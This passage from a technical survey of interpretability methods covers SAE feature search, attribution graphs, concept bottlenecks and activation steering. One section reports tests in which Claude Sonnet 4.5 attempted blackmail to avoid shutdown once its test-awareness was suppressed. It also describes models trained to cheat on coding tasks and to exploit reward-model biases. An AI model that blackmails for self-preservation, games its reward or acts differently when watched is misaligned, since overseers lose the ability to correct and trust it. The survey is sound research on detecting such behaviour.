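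Researchers looked for correlations between prompt features and response features in 10,000 examples from the data used to train Tulu 3, an open assistant model. Features for mathematics, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompts correlated with a feature for "hope" in the responses, because many answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". A language model that the researchers asked to find correlations in the same data missed this one.

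They then wrote new prompts to see what Tulu 3 had learned. It used the phrase mainly in problems that had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes in programming problems, while a comparable Llama model never used it. The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the training examples. This quirk is harmless, but the same search could find a harmful one, such as a link between a patient's age and overconfident medical advice.

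The search can only find what the dictionary covers. About 4,000 of the features had no description, possibly because the company that trained the dictionary had removed many harmful descriptions. This matters little when searching for a stock phrase, but an analyst looking for malicious examples would lack the most relevant descriptions.

### Internal evidence in safety assessments

Developers have started to use such methods on the models they release. Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on safety and capabilities, with each new Claude model. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) has sections on how internal representations changed during training and on suppressing representations related to being tested. For Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic experimented with several interpretability methods as part of its alignment assessment. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary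 of the card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), describes an SAE about two-thirds of the way through the model and the use of gradients to pick out the features that mattered. These features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts its analyses of the model's internals in a section on how reliable the assessment is. This is sensible, since a model may behave well because it represents the situation as a test, and its answers alone may not show this.

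Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, examined this possibility with a method that gives each word in a model's vocabulary its own direction. They calculate how a small change in a middle layer's activation h would change the final activation, now or at later tokens, and average the result over 1,000 texts. This gives a matrix J for each layer. Leaving out a normalisation step, the score for a word is

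s = u·(Jh)

where u is the vector with which the model scores that word as its next token. The highest-scoring words describe what the activation tends to make the model say, even if it does not say it in this case. The directions come with names, so nobody has to label them, but each covers only a single token, and the scores are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

In one test, Sonnet 4.5 managed a company's email. It read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Before it wrote anything, the top words included "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for about 30 words connected with tests and fiction, the model said the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none.

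The original result of 0 out of 180 therefore overstated the model's safety, although the model still refused in most runs after the change. The comparison was with the unaltered model, so some of the attempts may have resulted from the disruption of removing so many directions at once. Removing the same number of unrelated word directions would help test this.

Gurnee and colleagues also examined two models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, one of which had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary programming prompts, words such as "fake" and "secretly" ranked highly at the start of this model's answers, while a normally trained model showed almost none. The words already appeared after the model had trained on documents about cheating but before the reinforcement learning in which it learned to cheat. They may therefore partly reflect those documents,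 so a developer could not treat them as proof of misconduct.

The second model had a hidden aim of exploiting supposed biases in the system that scored its answers during training. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words even on unrelated questions, such as a multiplication problem, but never among the comparison model's. The researchers knew which words to look for, but an analyst who didn't would have had to notice them among more ordinary words such as "assistant" and "prompt".

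The absence of suspicious words is weaker evidence than their presence. Anthropic reports that Claude can still write fluently and recall simple facts when researchers block these representations. Gurnee and colleagues warn that misbehaviour might not require them either if the model has practised it enough.

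## Explaining a single decision in terms of concepts

Finding out why a model fails on many inputs shows how it behaves in general, but a doctor looking at one photograph needs to know which concepts led the classifier to call this lesion malignant and how much each one counted. The usual approach is to split the output into a contribution from each concept.

### Splitting a score into contributions

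Suppose the last step of a network is linear, so the score is u·h + b, where u is a list of weights and b is a constant. Suppose also that the activation is a sum of concept directions plus a remainder e that no concept covers. Then

score = c₁(u·w₁) + c₂(u·w₂) + … + u·e + b

Each concept contributes its amount multiplied by what one unit of it adds to the score. In the lesion classifier, u is (1, 1), b is −2 and there is no remainder. The contributions for Case A, the benign lesion with a ruler, are as follows.

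| | Amount | Score per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular border | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ruler | 2 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Constant | | | −2 |
| Total | | | 1.3 |

The ruler would have been enough for the answer "malignant" by itself, and the border would not.

An explanation is complete if the contributions add up to the output. Overlapping directions can make this sum wrong. If the analyst measures both concepts with their writing directions, she gets 1.7 units of border and 2.3 of ruler, and the contributions total 2.92 instead of 1.3 because she has counted the overlap twice. Measuring with reading directions avoids this error.

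Concepts missing from the list cause a less visible problem. If the analyst has only the border direction, her best approximation of the activation (1.7, 1.6) is 1.7 units of border, which leaves a remainder of (0, 1.6). The contributions are then 1.7 from the border, 1.6 from the remainder and −2 from the constant. They add up to the correct total of 1.3 even though the border gets more than three times its real share, so checking the total isn't enough to show that the individual contributions are correct.

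Dividing the credit between concepts is harder in nonlinear layers, and there may be no right way to do it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes parts of a network that act like AND gates, OR gates and adders. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 only if both a ruler and an irregular border are present. Removing either lowers the output by 1, so the two effects add up to 2. If either concept is enough, removing just one changes nothing, and the effects add up to 0. Adding each concept separately to an input that has neither gives the opposite pattern, which is why the study combines both kinds of test.

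### Networks whose contributions add up exactly

One solution is to build the network so that the sum always works. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, do this for image classifiers with B-cos layers, which have no constants. For an input x and a weight vector w of length 1, such a layer computes

(w·x)|cos(x, w)|^(B−1)

The cosine measures how well the input lines up with the weights, and a B above 1 weakens the output when they line up badly. For any one image, the cosine is a fixed number, so the layer multiplies its input by a fixed table of weights, and a chain of layers reduces to a single table. An SAE without constant terms sits between two layers, and the later layers receive only its reconstruction. Nothing the features leave out reaches the output, so the score for each class is exactly the sum of the features' contributions.

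On ImageNet, adding an SAE lowered accuracy by less than 3% and slightly increased the time to process 50,000 images, from 104 seconds to at most 112.

But even when the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the output, they do not predict what happens when a concept is removed, because the weights change with the input. For example, with B = 2, w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, all of it from the first entry of x. The second entry contributes zero, yet setting it to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3.

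Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore also ran deletion tests. Using eight images from each of 50 classes, they removed concepts in order of contribution and recorded how quickly the class score and accuracy fell. Both fell faster than when the researchers ranked the same concepts by gradients or by Sobol indices, which estimate importance from many random changes to the concepts. The Sobol ranking was at a disadvantage because there were too many concepts to use the 32 sampling rounds of an earlier method, so the researchers used 4. Even 4 rounds took more than 32,000 runs per image.

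In earlier layers, much of the drop came from a few features that were active on every image. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these encode the average activation. Deleting such a feature does damage, but a feature with the same value on every image can't explain why two images got different answers. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes the general problem that setting a constant component to zero can ruin the output, even though replacing it with its value from another input changes nothing. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues protected the always-active features from deletion, the sharp drop disappeared, but their ranking still did better than the others.

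They used the method to examine a picture of basketball that the network had classified as volleyball. Features for balls, jerseys, people in sports shirts and limbs contributed to both classes, while one feature contributed only to volleyball and another only to basketball. Both classes use the same dictionary, so the overlap is easy to see. CRAFT, which finds separate concepts for each class, produced a "floor" concept for each sport with no link between them. But the researchers report each contribution as a percentage of the class's own positive total. To learn why the network chose volleyball over basketball, one would have to subtract each concept's contribution to basketball from its contribution to volleyball.

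The features also still need names. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that people found some of them uninterpretable, and knowing a feature's exact contribution to a decision explains little if nobody understands the feature.

### Attribution graphs for language models

Most language models were not built this way, so researchers approximate them with more readable models. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons called an MLP, which processes each token separately. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the MLPs, the hardest part to interpret, with a cross-layer transcoder. This resembles an SAE but is trained to predict the MLPs' outputs from their inputs. Each of its features reads from one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

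For a given prompt, they then fix the attention at the values it had in the original model and add error terms for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. What remains is almost entirely linear. The contribution of feature s to a later feature t is

A = aₛ·w

where aₛ is the strength of s and w is the weight of all the direct linear paths from s to t. The contributions to t add up to its input before its threshold. The result is an attribution graph, which applies the sum from the lesion example to every active feature as well as to the output. A graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune it. This usually removes about 90% of the features and other nodes, and about 20% of the explained behaviour.

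*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model outputs "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. A shortcut that skips the Texas features also contributes. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the ones for California, the output changed to "Sacramento".

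The intervention matters because the graph describes the replacement model, not the original. The error terms make the replacement's output match the original's on the prompt, so the match is not evidence that both work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compared the graphs' predictions with the effects of switching off features in a small language model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72 for pairs of features. Other changes to the activations had similar effects in the original and the replacement one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. *DifFRACT* (2026) runs the same kind of check on an image generator.

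The error terms show how much is missing from the explanation. In one example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, features and prompt tokens supplied 80% of the input to the nodes, weighted by importance, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt without ending at an error term. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which trains a model to assign the contributions, likewise gives an SAE's error its own score instead of dividing it among the features.

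Holding attention fixed hides another part of the computation. When Claude chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph linked the answer to a feature for text that follows "(B)". The graph did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because attention had carried out that step.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate, without a fixed criterion, that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even these graphs can leave part of a decision unexplained. In one medical case, a patient had a sudden, severe headache, and features for bleeding around the brain led the model to ask about a stiff neck, which makes clinical sense. In another, the model asked a tired, breathless patient about chest pain, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model was weighing two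 heart conditions against each other.

Getting the overall picture from a graph also takes one to two hours, by the researchers' estimate, and confirming it takes longer. *circuit-tracer*, an open software library, computes the graphs and lets users test them by changing features. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the reading by grouping features with similar inputs and effects and having a language model describe each group.

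### Changing one concept and recomputing

A counterfactual test does not require dividing credit for a decision among the concepts. The analyst changes one concept, reruns the rest of the model and checks whether the decision changes. In Case A, removing the ruler changes the answer to "benign", while removing the border leaves the score at 0.8 and the answer unchanged. For someone asking whether the ruler decided the outcome, this is a more direct answer than "2.8 points".

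The test needs one run per concept, and it misses causes when any one of them is enough to produce the result, as with the OR gate. It can also push the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The attribution must predict the effects of a stated set of interventions within a given tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for the states those interventions produce. Few ordinary networks meet the second condition.

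Changing the input instead of the activation is less likely to produce unnatural states, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits a prompt into concepts, adds, removes or replaces one of them, and scores the new output. From many such edits, the method learns a written summary of which changes help or harm. In mathematical problems, adding irrelevant variables worsened GPT-5's answers but had little effect on o4-mini or the Gemini 2.5 models. The summary describes a tendency over many prompts, so establishing what mattered in one case still requires a new edit.

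Counterfactual tests can also check a language model's explanations of its own answers. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) gives a model a question with outside information that points to an answer, and prompts it to report whether it relied on that information. The model makes an omission error if the information influenced the answer but the report leaves it out, and a false attribution if the report cites information that had no influence. A doctor who sees only the answer and the report cannot detect either error.

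### Correcting a concept in a bottleneck model

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer g(ĉ) from predicted concepts ĉ, so an expert can correct the wrong values and have the model compute g(c′) from the corrected list. For example, a radiologist who sees a bone spur that the model missed can set "bone spur" to present, and the model recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues, who revived this design in 2020, tested such corrections by setting randomly chosen concepts to their true values and measuring how the error changed. Later studies mostly follow that procedure.

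An expert has little time, so it matters which concepts she checks first. Shin and colleagues (2023) compared strategies for choosing, including starting with the concepts the model is least sure about. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) tested this strategy on animal pictures with 85 attributes, and accuracy rose faster than with corrections in random order. However, the strategy leaves the model's confident mistakes until last, and an expert may be most needed for those.

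Corrections don't help if the model detects a concept correctly but misuses it, as in Case A. The expert could get the right answer there by declaring that the photograph has no ruler, but that would be false.

### Information hidden in concept scores

Correcting a concept score can even make a right answer wrong if the score encodes information beyond the concept it is named after. Suppose a bottleneck model gives "irregular border" a score of 0.9 for malignant lesions and 0.6 for benign ones that also have irregular borders, and answers "malignant" when the score is above 0.75. Every concept prediction is correct when rounded to present or absent, and every diagnosis is correct too. But if an expert confirms that one of these benign lesions has an irregular border and sets its score to 1, the model changes its diagnosis to "malignant".

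Researchers call this leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines it as the information that the predicted concepts ĉ give about the answer y beyond what the true concepts c give:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the example, the exact score determines the diagnosis, but knowing only that the border is irregular does not. The hidden information may be unrelated to the concept's name. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that stored the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" because this helped it predict "male". Leakage does not lower accuracy, so ordinary tests won't reveal it.

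A simple way to reduce leakage is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before computing the answer. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that giving each concept a whole vector instead of one number increases leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage score of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck model and 0.098 for a model with concept vectors, based on a single training run per design. A third design scored only 0.002, but this is because it predicts the answer from the image, so the answer does not depend on its concept scores.

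*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having. Lists of concepts are rarely complete, and a model that can use only the listed concepts does badly when an important one is missing, such as "scales" for recognising reptiles. The paper calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and its answers still improve as experts correct more concepts. To encourage benign leakage, it proposes training the model to answer well when all its concepts have been set to their true values, which would address the harmful correction described above.

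Leakage helps accuracy more than it helps the explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This seems too strong for a single decision. A model that uses only rounded concept scores may be wrong more often, but those scores account for its answer. With leakage, a contribution listed under "irregular border" may come from something else.

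### Making ordinary networks open to correction

Laguna and colleagues let an expert correct concepts in a network that has no bottleneck. They train a probe q to predict the concepts from the activation h, using a small set of labelled examples. When the expert supplies the values c′, they look for a new activation h′ that minimises

λL(q(h′), c′) + ‖h − h′‖

L is low when the probe's outputs on h′ match the expert's values, and the second term keeps h′ close to the original. The rest of the network then computes the answer from h′.

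In Case A, suppose the expert sets the ruler to 0 and leaves the border at 0.5. If λ is large, the new activation is almost exactly (0.5, 0), which is correct. If the probe covers only rulers, the smallest change that brings the ruler reading to 0 is along the reading direction and gives (1.7, 0). The score falls to −0.3, so the answer is still right, but the part of the ruler that overlaps with the border remains and now counts as border. With three units of ruler instead of two, the score would be 0.3 and the model would still classify the lesion as "malignant".

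Corrections improved the answers of ordinary networks on the animal pictures, but not on chest X-rays, where the network had to decide whether there was any abnormal finding. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the X-ray network may not rely much on the 13 concepts they tested, which were labels taken from radiologists' reports. They then fine-tuned the layers after the edited one so that corrected activations led to correct answers. This made corrections more effective than in a bottleneck model and slightly raised accuracy before any correction. Corrections are unusually powerful in this task because a confirmed disease already implies an abnormal finding.

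Fine-tuning also changes what the concepts can explain. If the original network ignored "fracture" and the tuned one responds to it, a doctor can now correct the tuned network. However, its response to her correction is not evidence of how the original network reached its decision.

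## Changing activations while the model runs

Once an explanation shows that a classifier based its diagnosis on a ruler in the image, the quickest correction is to change the activation at one layer each time the classifier runs. The later layers then compute from the changed activation. The weights stay the same, so switching the edit off restores the original model. Methods differ in how far they move the activation and for which inputs.

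### Adding, projecting and clamping

The simplest edit adds a multiple of a direction d:

h′ = h + αd

The strength α is the same for every input, so a negative α, used to remove the concept, also subtracts the concept's direction from inputs that never contained it.

Projection removes everything the activation has along a direction. If d has length 1, then

h′ = h − (d·h)d

and the dot product of h′ with d is zero for every input. The strength now depends on the input, but a single vector does both the reading and the writing. With a separate reading direction v and writing direction w, one can subtract only the measured amount:

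h′ = h − (v·h)w

In the lesion classifier, the ruler's writing direction is r = (0.6, 0.8) and its reading direction is v = (0, 1.25). The table gives the score after each edit for Cases A, B and C, where a positive score means "malignant". Case C is a new case, a malignant lesion with a ruler, and its activation is 3a + 2r = (4.2, 1.6).

| Edit | Case A (benign, ruler) | Case B (malignant, no ruler) | Case C (malignant, ruler) |
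|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Add −2r | −1.5 | −1.8 | 1 |
| Project out r | −1.92 | −1.52 | −1.52 |
| Subtract the measured amount | −1.5 | 1 | 1 |

Projection measures the ruler with r, which also picks up part of the border, so the model misses both cancers. Adding −2r gives the right answer for the two photographs with a ruler but not for the one without, and only the last edit is right for all three.

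Clamping does something similar with an SAE feature. The procedure of Templeton and colleagues, which Jørgensen and Hansen also follow, first computes the reconstruction ĥ and its error, e = h − ĥ. It then sets the strength of feature i to a chosen value α, computes the reconstruction again, and adds e back. Everything except feature i cancels out, which leaves

h′ = h + (α − fᵢ)dᵢ

If the target is 10, the activation moves by 7 units of dᵢ when the feature has strength 3 and by 10 units when the feature is inactive. Clamping to zero subtracts the measured amount, so an ideal dictionary for the lesion classifier would reproduce the last row of the table. Without the error term, the later layers would receive only the reconstruction and lose whatever the dictionary fails to capture, even if nobody changed a feature.

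### Suppressing shortcuts in image classifiers

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is the method with which Anders and colleagues suppress the shortcuts they find by grouping heatmaps. Its projective version, P-ClArC, does not reduce the reading to zero, because ordinary images seldom have a reading of zero. It moves each image to the average of clean images:

h′ = h − (v·(h − z))v

Here v is the shortcut's CAV, scaled to length 1, and z is the average activation of images without the shortcut. The edit applies to every image and has no strength to tune, because it moves each activation along v just far enough to match z in that direction.

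This leaves clean images largely unchanged only if they all have nearly the same reading along v, which requires the other concepts to be perpendicular to it. Suppose the clean lesion photographs contain 1.5 units of irregular border on average, so z = (1.5, 0), and the direction is r. Case A then scores −0.66, which is correct. Cases B and C both score −0.26, which is closer to the threshold than with plain projection but still a missed cancer.

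Anders and colleagues tested P-ClArC on handwritten digits, after colouring 20% of the digits in one class. When they coloured test digits from every class, the edited networks were more accurate than the unedited ones. Projecting out random directions instead made accuracy much worse, so the improvement depended on the direction.

On ImageNet, the best layer for the edit depended on the shortcut. Simple patterns, such as a laptop lid always rendered from the same angle, were easier to remove near the input, while mannequin heads were easier to remove in a later layer. The edit can also suppress the wrong feature. In the class "stole", the shortcut was rounded picture corners, but all the example pictures with rounded corners also showed the same person in the same blue stole. An edit in a middle layer reduced the relevance of the corners, but an edit in a later layer mainly reduced the relevance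 of the stole, which is the object the network is supposed to recognise.

The augmentative version, A-ClArC, adds the shortcut to training images of all classes, or adds its direction to their activations, and then fine-tunes the network. The shortcut no longer predicts any one class, so the network learns to rely on something else. Some of the original digit networks were right only 10% of the time when all test digits were coloured. After this fine-tuning, all of them did almost as well on the coloured digits as on the usual test set, where they reached about 99%. Each shortcut requires a further round of training.

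Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, tested the assumption behind P-ClArC by pasting light reflections onto skin photographs and comparing the resulting change in activations with two kinds of CAV. A CAV made from classifier weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 with the change. A pattern-based CAV, which models how the activation varies with the concept and is thus a writing direction, reached 0.62. But the pattern-based CAV also responded to pale skin and white patches in photographs without reflections, so projecting it out of every photograph's activations would remove useful information.

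Their remedy, reactive ClArC, runs the network once, checks a condition, and repeats the later layers with the projection only if the condition holds. They tested three triggers:

- The network predicts a class associated with the shortcut.
- A separate classifier detects the shortcut in the image.
- Both of these are true.

The first trigger is useful when a concept is a shortcut for one class but legitimate for another. For example, a network should not treat stripes on a hurdle as evidence of a horse, but it needs stripes to recognise zebras. Bareeva and colleagues also suggest letting an expert trigger the correction after looking at an explanation.

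They applied the method to three shortcuts in a public collection of skin photographs: band-aids, skin markers and reflections. The first number in the table is the percentage of correct answers on photographs without these shortcuts, and the second is the percentage after they pasted a reflection onto every photograph.

| Correction | ResNet18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 / 50.1 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 85.3 / 57.9 |
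| Always on | 61.0 / 45.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 51.5 / 51.7 |
| Predicted class | 83.3 / 59.5 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 |
| Detected shortcut | 83.0 / 46.2 | 79.2 / 27.6 | 83.5 / 59.8 |
| Both | 83.0 / 50.3 | 79.2 / 27.4 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

The triggers prevent most of the damage to clean photographs, but they also weaken the correction. In VGG16, the permanent correction raised accuracy on photographs with reflections by almost 37 points, while the reactive version, which applies the correction only when it detects a shortcut, raised it by fewer than 8. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that their triggers sometimes failed to fire, which leaves the fault uncorrected. The claim that the reactive version always beats the uncorrected network is slightly too strong, since ResNet18 did worse with the detector than with no correction.

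Results were less encouraging in a test with planted backdoors. The researchers added a green box to some pictures of one bird species and labelled them as another, so that the box alone determined the answer. The correction raised ResNet18's accuracy on pictures with the box from 12% to at least 97%. It did not help VGG16 or EfficientNet-B0 with any trigger, which suggests that a single direction did not capture how these networks used the box.

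In the lesion example, triggering on the predicted class would not help, because the classifier predicts "malignant" in both Case A and Case B. A ruler detector would leave Case B unchanged and allow Case A to be corrected. It would also trigger the projection in Case C, where the classifier would still miss the cancer. A trigger protects only images without the shortcut, and the results for other images still depend on the quality of the directions.

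### Conditional steering in language models

Adding a refusal direction to a language model's activations makes it refuse dangerous requests. It also makes it refuse harmless ones, such as a request to name two countries that use the euro. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, therefore use a second vector to decide when to steer. Their method, CAST, has a behaviour vector d, which causes the refusal, and a condition vector c, which detects the type of request:

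h′ = h + αd if s > θ, and h′ = h otherwise

Here s is the cosine similarity between the activation h and its projection onto c, which equals the absolute value of the cosine similarity between h and c. In practice, the researchers add a nonlinear step to this calculation.

To find the condition vector, they ran 4,050 harmful and 4,050 harmless prompts through the model, averaged the activations over each prompt, and took the direction along which these averages vary most. For the behaviour vector, they did the same with instructions followed by either a refusal or a compliant opening, such as "Sure! Let me". They then used an automatic search to choose the layer for the check, the threshold θ, and whether to steer above or below it. They chose the strength α and the layers for the behaviour vector by hand.

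In one model, Hermes 2 Pro, the search produced a rule to steer when the similarity s was below 0.048. A low s indicates a harmful prompt here, so s separates the two sets of prompts but doesn't measure how harmful a prompt is.

The table shows the percentage of prompts that each of three models refused before and after conditional steering. The researchers tested the models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they had not used to find the vectors.

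| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 → 90.7 | 0 → 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 → 86.2 | 5.2 → 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 → 83.3 | 1.0 → 2.4 |

For comparison, Llama 2 Chat 13B, which was trained to refuse harmful requests, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3% of the harmless ones. The steered models come close to these rates without changes to their weights, and most of the experiments take less than an hour to reproduce. However, the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so the condition vector may partly detect a difference in style. Harmless questions about dangerous subjects would be a harder test.

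Users can also combine conditions, for example to make a model refuse both hate speech and requests for legal opinions. Reversing the comparison makes a model refuse everything except one category, such as health questions. This worked better for categories that differ clearly from the rest. For example, a model restricted to hate speech refused other requests more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions.

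How well CAST works depends heavily on its trigger. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) tested CAST on reducing toxic text, and the best triggers for three small models had F1 scores of only 70–73%. It reports that the all-or-nothing trigger often left the steering off, so toxicity fell only a little, especially in Gemma 2 2B. The paper's own method instead varies the steering strength with the input. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports that CAST's published implementation checks the condition only while the model processes the prompt, so it can't catch a harmful subject that first comes up partway through the answer.

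Papers still often use CAST as a point of comparison. *PatchBench* (2026) does so in measuring the collateral damage of activation edits. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) compares CAST with angular steering, which rotates the activation within a plane instead of adding a vector, so the activation keeps its length. One version of angular steering rotates only activations that already point partly towards the target direction.

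### Choosing a feature for each token

CAST uses the same behaviour vector throughout an answer, although a concept that helps at one token may be useless at the next. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, train a small network to pick a new SAE feature at every token the model writes. The network takes the current activation at one layer as input, selects one of about 16,000 features, and adds its decoder vector:

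h′ = h + αdᵢ

The method steers at every token, so it has no trigger. The researchers set α once for each task, using the average activation strengths on training examples the model answered correctly. They train the selecting network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the finished answer is correct or, in safety tests, when a classifier detects a refusal. The network can choose only from a small starting set and the features active in the answer so far, which keeps it from settling on the same few features every time.

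The table shows the percentage of successful answers from Gemma 2 2B.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 52.1 | 55.4 |
| BBQ (questions that invite stereotypes, ambiguous part) | 60.2 | 65.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.6 | 55.7 |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 41.5 | 49.1 |
| XSTest (answering harmless requests) | 86.4 | 87.6 |

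Most of the improvement on MMLU came from the format of the answers. In a separate comparison, restricting the model's answers to A, B, C or D raised its accuracy from 51.5% to 55.2%, and steering reached 55.6%. On HarmBench, always amplifying the most active feature gave 48%, about one point less than the trained selection. The result without steering varied there by about nine points between runs. The clearest benefit was on the ambiguous BBQ questions, where amplifying random features or the most active one did not help.

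Three ways of changing the strength from token to token lowered the GSM8K score from 55.7% to about 41%. Cho and colleagues think the selecting network learns which features work at one particular strength, so using a different strength after training disrupts its choices.

They acknowledge that other steering methods can be as accurate or more accurate with less computation, and they recommend theirs mainly for diagnosis. The method records which feature it amplified at each token. If two runs produce the same text up to some point, then amplify different features and reach different answers, the analyst knows where the choice of feature mattered. But the unsteered model may not use the features that help when amplified to produce its answer.

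A different approach adjusts the strength for each input by optimisation. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, average the SAE feature strengths of examples with each possible attribute, such as a safe, short or long path through a grid. These averages p₁, p₂ and so on are called prototypes. Given the feature strengths f for a draft answer, the probability of the target attribute k is

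P(k) = exp(−‖f − pₖ‖²) / (exp(−‖f − p₁‖²) + exp(−‖f − p₂‖²) + …)

The method repeatedly moves f in the direction that raises log P(k) fastest. Working out the gradient gives

2(pₖ − P(1)p₁ − P(2)p₂ − …)

so the push goes from the probability-weighted average of the prototypes towards the target. It fades as P(k) approaches 1, and the method stops when it is small enough. An answer that already has the attribute receives almost no push.

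Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas apply this to queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens a model's attention draws on. In their tests, editing the residual stream at the same layer disturbed later layers 10 to 100 times as much as editing the queries. They report that their method matched or beat prompting and other kinds of steering on planning, writing style and truthfulness. It is slower than adding a fixed vector because it needs a draft answer and then several optimisation steps.

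### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

With most language models, an easier way to get more of a concept is to ask for it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope features. The model had to follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answer, for example by mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge when answering a cooking question.

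A second language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and any zero makes the whole score zero. A weak push that leaves out the concept and a strong push that turns the answer into nonsense therefore both score zero. The researchers chose the strength using five instructions per concept and tested it on five others.

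Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. ReFT-r1 was the only steering method that came close to them. It learns a single direction for both detecting and adding the concept, from 144 labelled examples or fewer. SAEs did worse than a difference of means.

The comparison puts SAEs at a disadvantage because the task depends on accurate feature labels. If a feature is labeled "baseball" but represents sports in general, steering with it may get no points for the concept, whereas a prompt can name baseball directly. In their partial rebuttal of May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen addressed this by matching features to people's topic tags. Those features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, but still scored below prompting.

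Besides using better labels, Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the strength separately for each feature, generating 20 answers at each of 20 strengths, which is far more tuning than AxBench allowed. They also compared their results with the published LoRA score, which was measured on different concepts. Prompting scored higher on their simpler concepts, so LoRA might have too. The rebuttal shows that AxBench underestimated SAE features, but it doesn't establish that they are as good as fine-tuning.

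Their features nearly matched prompting on the concept score alone, so most of the remaining gap must come from answers that are less fluent or follow the instruction less well. This fits their description of feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model. They consider steering less useful in production than in research.

A prompt is therefore the better first choice for getting a language model to write about a topic or in a certain style. Steering is worth considering when a prompt is unavailable or unreliable. An image classifier like the one for skin lesions takes no instructions, so one has to edit its activations or change its weights. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas point out that small open models can fail to follow instructions in a long prompt. Lee and colleagues found that conditional steering restricted a model to one type of request better than a prompt did for most of the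 categories they tried. Steering is also the most direct way to test whether a direction has the effect its name suggests.

Changing activations requires access to them, which companies that offer a model only through an online service rarely give customers. The correction also exists only in the software that runs the model. If another hospital copies the lesion classifier's weights without that software, its copy will still mistake rulers for evidence of cancer.

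## Changing the weights

If the correction is in the weights, every copy of the lesion classifier includes it. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) gives two more reasons to change the weights rather than steer with SAE features: running an SAE alongside the model takes a lot of extra computation, and anyone who has the weights can leave the steering out.

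A weight edit affects every input, and undoing it requires a copy of the old weights. Steering is therefore better while the analyst is still testing a direction, or when the correction should apply only under some condition. A weight edit suits a concept that should never influence the answer, such as the ruler.

### From an activation edit to a weight edit

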